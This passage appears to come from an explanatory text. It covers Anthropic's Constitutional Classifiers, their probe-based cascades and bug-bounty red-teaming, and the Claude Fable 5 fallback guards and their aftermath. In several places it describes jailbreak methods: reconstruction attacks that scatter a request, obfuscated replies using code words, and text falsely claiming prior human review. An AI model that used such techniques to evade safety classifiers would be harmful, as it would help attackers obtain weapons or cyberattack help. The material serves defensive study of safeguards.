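The classifiers worked best when the team built them from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, rather than from a finished chatbot. This is probably because safety training had already taught the chatbot a broader idea of harm than the one in the constitution. For example, it may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution makes finer distinctions.

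### One classifier for the request and one for the reply

The 2025 system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier is a language model that reads the request and predicts whether it is harmful. It also learned to block requests that set up a code or cipher, because the output classifier could not interpret a reply written in one.

The output classifier scores the reply at every token, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does. Each score estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given the text so far. A version that generated its classification as text was more accurate on finished replies, but Anthropic chose the token-by-token version because it was simpler to use with streaming.

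Training this classifier raised a problem about which score to correct. In use, only the highest score so far matters, since the system cannot take back a decision to stop. But if training corrects only the highest-scoring token, the classifier learns from one token per reply and its training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one method to the other:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t))

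Here s(t) is the score at token t, and p(t) is the prediction that training compares with the correct label. The weight ω starts at 0, so every token counts separately, and rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through training.

The system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the output classifier stopped the reply only after harmful information had appeared in it.

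### The first red-teaming programme

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults. It invited 405 people and described the system's design to them, and 183 actively took part. These participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000.

None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. In nine reports, the model answered more than six questions at that level. When the team counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and the most successful tester got six across several reports.

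The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, however, and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The result shows that guards can resist skilled attackers for a long time if they are allowed to refuse many harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the testers' prompts. Without safeguards, the main model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. The rate is low probably because testers often changed a question so much that the answer was no longer harmful. Ordinary refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

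To estimate what this might mean for a real weapons project, the team imagined a process with 50 steps that must all succeed. They assumed a 95% chance of success at each step with detailed help and 50% with partial help. They also assumed that an attacker facing the guard gets detailed help with 60% of steps and partial help with the rest, which is roughly what their best tester achieved. The average chance per step is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% with detailed help at every step to about 2 in a million with the guard in place.

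The team presents the calculation only as an illustration. It shows why partial protection can matter, but a real attacker could repeat a failed step or ask a follow-up question.

### Refusals and cost in the improved version

Sharma and colleagues then built smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of allowed content and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. People did not try to break this version for the paper, so this result is weaker evidence than the bounty results.

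In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic said in its announcement of the system that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. Nearly all of this came from the input classifier, because the average request, including earlier conversation and attached text, had about 19,300 tokens, while the average reply had about 600.

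The classifiers affect chemists much more than the overall refusal rate indicates. Of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% that the main model would have answered. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of questions written by specialists. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

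For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Outside a demonstration, an attacker would have to test an answer in a laboratory, and Anthropic could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers.

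### Two weaknesses in the first design

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of attack that further testing uncovered. Both work because each classifier reads only one side of the exchange.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through a longer, harmless-looking text, so the input classifier never receives the request in one piece. The main model then puts the pieces back together and answers. The attack resembles splitting a harmful aim over several turns, but it fits into one message.

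In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker tells the main model to disguise its reply, as in the earlier "food flavorings" example. Some disguises, such as standard text encodings, are recognisable from the reply alone, but private code words may not be.

These tricks also make the main model less capable, because it has to keep up the disguise while solving the problem. When the team tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four possible answers. The first attack therefore left little of the model's scientific ability, but the second preserved about half of its advantage over guessing. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

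### Reading both sides together

The 2026 design replaces the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then checks each new batch of tokens together with the request as the main model writes its reply.

This makes reconstruction attacks easier to detect, because the main model often reassembles the hidden request at the start of its reply. The classifier can then recognise the danger even if the original message looked harmless. Disguised replies are also harder to get past the classifier, because the request usually contains the key to decoding them.

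Anthropic's existing input classifier worked well when it also received the reply, so Anthropic did not have to train a new one. Computation rose by 50%, because a fairly large model now read the replies, which a smaller one had handled before.

Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the two-classifier system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by more than half. But with so few vulnerabilities, two equally strong systems would show a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time by chance.

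The exchange classifier also took longer to break. Four jailbreaks got the older system to answer all eight questions, and the testers estimated that these took 27 hours on average. Only one jailbreak did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

### What a cascade saves

To use less compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. Only the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, can cause a refusal. The smaller one can therefore have a low threshold and catch most attacks without annoying users with its false alarms.

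Suppose the larger classifier costs 3 units per exchange and the smaller one costs 1. Over 1,000 exchanges, of which the first stage escalates 10% to the second, the costs are:

- First stage: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 units
- Second stage: 100 × 3 = 300 units
- Total: 1,300 units, of which the first stage accounts for 77%

Running the larger classifier on every exchange would take 3,000 units of compute. Together, the changes reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but much of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software. Replacing the old exchange classifier with the new second-stage classifier would by itself have cut compute to a third.

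Most of the remaining compute goes to the first stage, which uses 1,000 of the 1,300 units. Reducing that stage's compute to almost nothing would save nearly all of those 1,000 units, while escalating half as many exchanges would save only 150.

### A probe that reads every layer

A probe can be such a first stage because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. In earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

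A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum z is a log-odds score, with 0 for a 50% chance of harm:

z(t) = W · a(t) + b

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and Anthropic's probe uses the activations from all of them. The probe performed worse as the team removed layers from its input.

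For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

**Smoothing.** To keep one accidental high score from stopping a good reply, the team replaced each score during training with the average over the last 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) / 16

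If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −3, the average is about −2.3, which still indicates harmless text. If all 16 score 3, the average is 3. Anthropic tried other window lengths and found that about 16 worked best. The deployed system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

An average over the whole exchange would hide a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token text scored 5 and the rest scored −2, the average would rise only to −1.99. Kramár and colleagues had this problem with Google's probes and also addressed it by looking for the highest score, either at single tokens or within short windows.

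The training labels, like those for Qwen3Guard-Stream, cover whole exchanges and do not mark where the harm begins. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, an ordinary loss (the measure of error that training reduces) would train the probe to assign that opening a 50% chance of harm.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight that grows with its score:

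L = Σ w(t) × BCE(y, σ(z̄(t)))

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The function σ turns a score into a probability, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the standard loss for one prediction. The sum in the second formula covers all positions s, so the weights add up to 1. The setting τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores, and Anthropic used τ = 1.

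The table applies this to a harmful exchange with four positions, using invented scores. The first two positions belong to a harmless opening.

| Position | Smoothed score | Ordinary loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, harmless opening | −4 | 4.018 | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| 2, harmless opening | −4 | 4.018 | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| 3, harmful | 2 | 0.127 | 0.269 | 0.034 |
| 4, harmful | 3 | 0.049 | 0.730 | 0.035 |

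The probe's scores are correct at every position. But a loss that weighted the positions equally would be 2.05, nearly all of it from the opening, and training on it would raise the opening's scores. The weighted loss is only 0.075, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless.

The same formula heavily penalizes false alarms. If a harmless exchange has three positions that score −4 and one that scores 3, the high score gets 99.7% of the weight and the loss is 3.04, compared with 0.78 under equal weights.

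Smoothing and weighting each reduced the probe's attack success rate, and combining them reduced it most. The best probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks on a set of about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is one reason to keep a second stage.

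Cunningham and colleagues cut these exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test does not show how the probe handles the very long texts that one of Google's simple probes failed on. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on such texts takes more than ten times the resources of training on shorter ones.

### The final score

In the complete January 2026 system, the probe monitors every exchange as the main model writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

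final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Here are three invented exchanges that the probe has escalated. The example assumes that the system refuses if the final score is above 0, though Anthropic has not published its real threshold.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's question about how an antidote works | 2.0 | −3.0 | 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25 | answer |
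| Undisguised request for a weapon | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.10 + 0.675 = 1.775 | refuse |
| Disguised request that misleads the classifier | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2.20 − 0.45 = 1.75 | refuse |

The classifier corrects the probe's false alarm in the student's case, and the probe's high score compensates for the classifier's mistake in the disguised case.

Combining the two guards helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. The team checked this by comparing how the guards ranked the red-teaming exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers of different sizes did, although all of them had learned from the same kind of data. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also let through fewer attacks than the other pair. The team chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges it used for testing, so the measured gain may be slightly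 too high, but the result for the probe and the Haiku classifier varied little when the weights were close to equal.

During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. At that rate, 1,000 exchanges in the example above would use 55 × 3 = 165 units instead of 1,300, which matches the eightfold saving the team reports. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

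### How other companies' probes differ

Kramár and colleagues describe a Google cascade in which the language model checks only the uncertain cases, so the probe can flag an obvious attack on its own. This cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as running the language model on every request. In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

Alfano and colleagues compare the designs of several companies' probes, including their own at Reflection AI:

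| Developer | How the probe processes one token's activations | How it combines tokens | What each training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Moving average | One turn |
| Google | Small neural network | Highest average within short windows | Whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Learned weights, with older tokens counting less | One turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Memory updated at each token | A single request, action or explanation |

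Reflection AI's probe uses Anthropic's weighted loss, but applies it to each labelled passage separately. In three comparisons, probes trained on labelled passages were better at finding the harmful part of a session, while probes trained on one label per session were better at deciding whether a session contained any harm. Labelling passages is therefore useful for a system that has to stop in the right place, but not necessarily for one that only selects sessions for review.

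This probe can also outperform a general language model on some tasks. In the test where it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the text in a single step, detected 72.7%. On separate requests about computer security, with a stricter threshold, the probe detected 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 detected only 57.6% of the harmful requests, but it flagged just 0.13% of the harmless ones. A text classifier may therefore be the better choice when almost no false alarms are acceptable.

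### Four systems compared

The table shows Anthropic's results for the four designs. Compute is relative to the two-classifier design, and vulnerabilities are jailbreaks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
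| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The refusal rates are harder to interpret because Anthropic has published two very different figures for the older design. The 0.38% figure, from 2025, is the increase in refusals over 5,000 sampled conversations, for classifiers that covered chemical weapons. The 0.073% figure was measured on live traffic, for a later version of the two-classifier design that covered all four types of weapon and whose thresholds were set on WildChat.

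Anthropic's announcement describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured from 0.38%. Measured from 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the earlier cascade. The change for users since the two-classifier design is therefore modest, and the main benefit of the final system is that it costs Anthropic much less to run.

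### How Anthropic measured resistance to attack

The campaigns used the eight-question test described earlier. For each question, a language model compiled a grading rubric from details in answers by a model without safeguards.

A rubric makes it possible to grade thousands of answers, but testers can exploit it. In the 2025 programme, some testers reworded a question until it was almost harmless, but the answer still shared enough details with the rubric to score well. Others obtained very long answers that scored points because they contained so much material. Sharma and colleagues thought the scores greatly overstated how useful many of these answers would be to an attacker.

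The graders could also err in the other direction. During the public demonstration, the grading model refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if it had run the grader again.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the final system. Anthropic estimated the hours from usage records and left out people whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, since they might have joined only for free access to the model. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No jailbreak got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

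This is good evidence that the final system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the earlier cascade. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time.

The campaigns also differed. Before testing the first cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for jailbreaks that worked on every question and less for narrower ones. These changes probably helped attackers, so the later systems may have looked weaker than they were. The four systems also did not all protect the same version of Claude, although the team believes the classifiers matter more than the main model.

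Faults outside the classifiers can also let harmful text through. In the 2025 bounty, a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the reply, which made it look as though one tester had found a universal jailbreak. The system would have leaked text even with a perfect classifier, so Anthropic recommends testing the whole system end to end.

### Attacks from outside the bounty

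No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote. Because a bounty measures only what its participants find, its result alone would have made the system look safer than it was.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers also found serious faults. Some early classifiers missed harmful content if the text falsely stated that a person had already reviewed it, a fault Anthropic has since fixed. The testers developed a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack.

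Automation has since made such testing much faster. In February 2026 UK AISI announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a comparison of its own automated red-teaming system with human bounty hunters on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of its classifiers. The automated system did better than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

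## Claude Fable 5: sending flagged requests to a less capable model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with guards that use fallback. If the guards flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which came out on the same day with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved organisations, mainly ones that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic judged that without guards the model could help people cause serious damage, particularly through cyberattacks.

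### What triggers a fallback

Fable 5's guards extend Anthropic's earlier classifiers to more subjects. They cover three areas:

- Cybersecurity, including the exploitation of software flaws and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it.
- Biology and chemistry. At launch, most requests in these fields triggered a fallback.
- Distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

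Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the biology guard because it feared that well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky research, and because the new model was better at practical scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task.

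Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty for the cybersecurity guard without finding a universal jailbreak. Another partner sent single harmful requests, such as asking for help planning a cyberattack, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Such single-request attacks are easy for a guard to stop, though. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test, and that result is better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

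### When fallback is better than refusal

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". This is true for harmless requests, since a student whose question about cell division triggers the biology guard still gets a good answer.

Sending a harmful request to a second model is as safe as refusing it only if the second model lacks the dangerous ability or refuses the request itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's main cybersecurity test at launch did not check this, because it ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright. Fable 5 made no progress on the attack tasks in that mode, which shows that the guards triggered, but an attacker using the real product would have received Opus 4.8's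 response.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, an update released in September, reports that the guards triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity ability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on such tasks. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 does. This is a reasonable standard when the less capable model is already public, but it does not show how much harm Opus 4.8 can do.

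The right second model also depends on the kind of request. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, show a large gap in some skills and none in others. The first two rows of the table come from a test on open-source programs, and the last row comes from a test on the Firefox browser. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
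|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Attempts that earned the top score for exploiting one | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

If a guard redirected a request for finding flaws to Opus 5, it would withhold almost no help from the user. Redirecting a request to write an exploit would make a real difference, although Opus 5 still succeeded in over half of the Firefox attempts. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also has its own guards in normal use, which could stop some of these requests.

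Anthropic uses Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz's review of that model's system card, describes the model as close to Fable 5 on many practical tasks but weaker in cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Such a model is nearly ideal as a fallback because users with harmless questions lose little when redirected to it, while attackers lose more. Anthropic has to recheck the gap in capabilities whenever it changes either model.

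### The safety margin

A fallback disrupts the user less than a refusal does, so a developer can trigger it more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its guards to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The effect is like lowering the threshold for flagging, because a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

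After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity guard is supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What the guard should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for the general public |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
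| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, questions about old flaws | Allow |

In penetration testing, security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Their requests differ from a criminal's in who is asking and whether they have permission, and a guard cannot reliably determine either from the conversation. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category until it can better limit access to people it has vetted.

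Most of the safety margin is in the low-risk category, and some is in the benign one. For the user, any blocked harmless request is a false positive, whether the block was deliberate or a mistake.

The margin also changes what counts as a serious jailbreak, and Anthropic describes three degrees of severity. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the guard, but the request is inside the margin and unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. With a wide margin, many successful attacks will be minor, so the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger. But this reasoning depends on the margin being in the right place, and Anthropic decides which behaviours belong in it.

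### Complaints in the first days

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. The guard system described in the previous section flagged 0.05% of traffic, but that figure is not per session. If sessions averaged 20 exchanges and flags were independent, a rate of 5% per session would correspond to about 0.26% per exchange, roughly five times the earlier system's rate.

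The fallback rate also varies widely between users, which an average over all of them doesn't show. Someone who uses Fable 5 to edit letters may never see a fallback, while a biologist would have seen them constantly at launch because the guard covered most of biology.

Users soon posted examples of flagged requests online. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the cybersecurity and biology filters as apparently quite sensitive and frustrating to users, but accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent. The Context (2026), a commentary site, discusses security researchers' complaint that the guard mainly hurts people who follow the rules and barely inconveniences real adversaries. It agrees with Anthropic that it was right to start strict and loosen later, but criticises the guard for judging intent only by matching keywords.

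A guard with a very wide margin flags a subject almost regardless of what the user wants to do with it, so from the outside it can look like keyword matching, although these guards don't work that way. The claim that the guards barely inconvenience real adversaries is harder to support. Anthropic's red-teaming results suggest that getting past them takes considerable skill and time, which would stop many attackers but not all.

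### A safeguard that users could not see

The strongest criticism concerned a fourth safeguard, which covered requests about developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Willison (2026), a software developer, drew attention to it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, which quoted the system card Anthropic had published with Fable 5. Anthropic said it was concerned that recent models could speed up their own development. It added that using Claude to develop competing models already violated its terms of service.

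According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned for this guard to make Fable 5 less effective at such work without telling the user, whereas the other guards refused or switched models. Its methods included changing the user's prompt and applying steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

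By 11 June Anthropic had reversed the decision. It announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in cybersecurity and biology, and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also revised the system card to describe the new fallback.

In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard because they see a notice whenever they trigger it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard gives attackers no such signal, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests, release it quickly and expect very few false positives. The company called the decision to hide it "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

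Secrecy has the advantage Anthropic describes, but it also makes the remaining errors more harmful. A user who receives a deliberately weakened answer may spend hours looking for a fault in their own code, or conclude from a comparison that the model is worse than it is. Because they do not know about the intervention, they cannot complain about it or respond by switching to another model. Anthropic would receive few reports of mistakes, and outsiders could not easily check its claim that mistakes are rare.

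Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users of the visible version might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The notice doesn't resolve his objection, since an AI researcher whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 still cannot use Fable 5 for the work.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

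On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from using the models, even those inside the United States. The controls took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

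Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and tested whether other models could reproduce the results. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos-class models.

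These tests also show a limit of fallback, which withholds only the abilities that the second model lacks. If the guard had flagged the requests in the Amazon report, they would have gone to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's evidence. Unless Opus 4.8 or its own guards refused, the user would have received similar help.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers only a technique Anthropic already knew about. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

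The new classifier fixes a gap that Anthropic itself considered minor, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) presents the added restrictions as a response to the government's security concerns. The fix may have been worth the extra false flags to end the suspension, during which nobody could use Fable 5, but the evidence that it made anyone safer is weak.

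The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

### A proposed severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute had shown that AI companies and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was, and so no agreed point at which to act. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early draft scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four criteria.

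| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public |

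The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. The sum of the scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level calculated from the sum but not lower it. They can raise it, for instance, when the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or when no fix is possible soon.

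Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. Such a jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would also have a capability gain of zero and rank as CJS-0. That result depends entirely on the comparison with other models, which Anthropic made after the government had acted. The scale would therefore settle such disputes only if someone trusted by both sides could make the comparison quickly. The moving baseline is also a problem, because a given jailbreak scores lower as freely available models get better at attacks, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous.

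Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS, which security teams have used for two decades to score software vulnerabilities. A software vulnerability is usually a defect in a particular version of a program, whereas a jailbreak can work on some attempts and fail on others. The ease-of-weaponisation criterion partly allows for this, because a technique that needs many retries scores lower.

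Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It also set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock and opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreak reports.

### The August update to the biology guard

Anthropic reduced false positives in biology with an update on 7 August, two months after the launch. In testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The effect on all fallbacks is smaller and depends on how many of them concern biology. If half did, the total would fall by about 42.5%.

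Anthropic explained that it had blocked almost all biology at launch because harmful and useful research are hard to tell apart. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic believed that someone with harmful aims could disguise dangerous work as such research, and that a mistake could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for all users by weeks or months.

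To improve precision, Anthropic rewrote the guard's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, and Anthropic then retrained the classifier.

After the update, Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and help doctors and nurses more with clinical tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits. Fable 5 still handed over these requests, now to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still could not be used for professional biology research or drug development.

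### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the release partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards.

In the biggest change to the cybersecurity policy, Fable 5.1 lets any user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have the source code of their own systems, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program. Anthropic admits that this distinction is imperfect, because some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. But the form of the code is still a better test than the subject of the request, because it is visible in the conversation and differs between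 typical attackers and defenders.

The new policy reverses Anthropic's approach in June, when a report that Fable 5 could identify vulnerabilities led to export controls and the company tightened the guard in response. Less than three months later, it allowed all users to search source code for flaws.

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% figure probably repeats the August reduction, since Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

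To measure false positives in cybersecurity, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions with two earlier Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was also better at cyberattacks. The same can happen with each new generation, so more precise classifiers do not necessarily interrupt users less.

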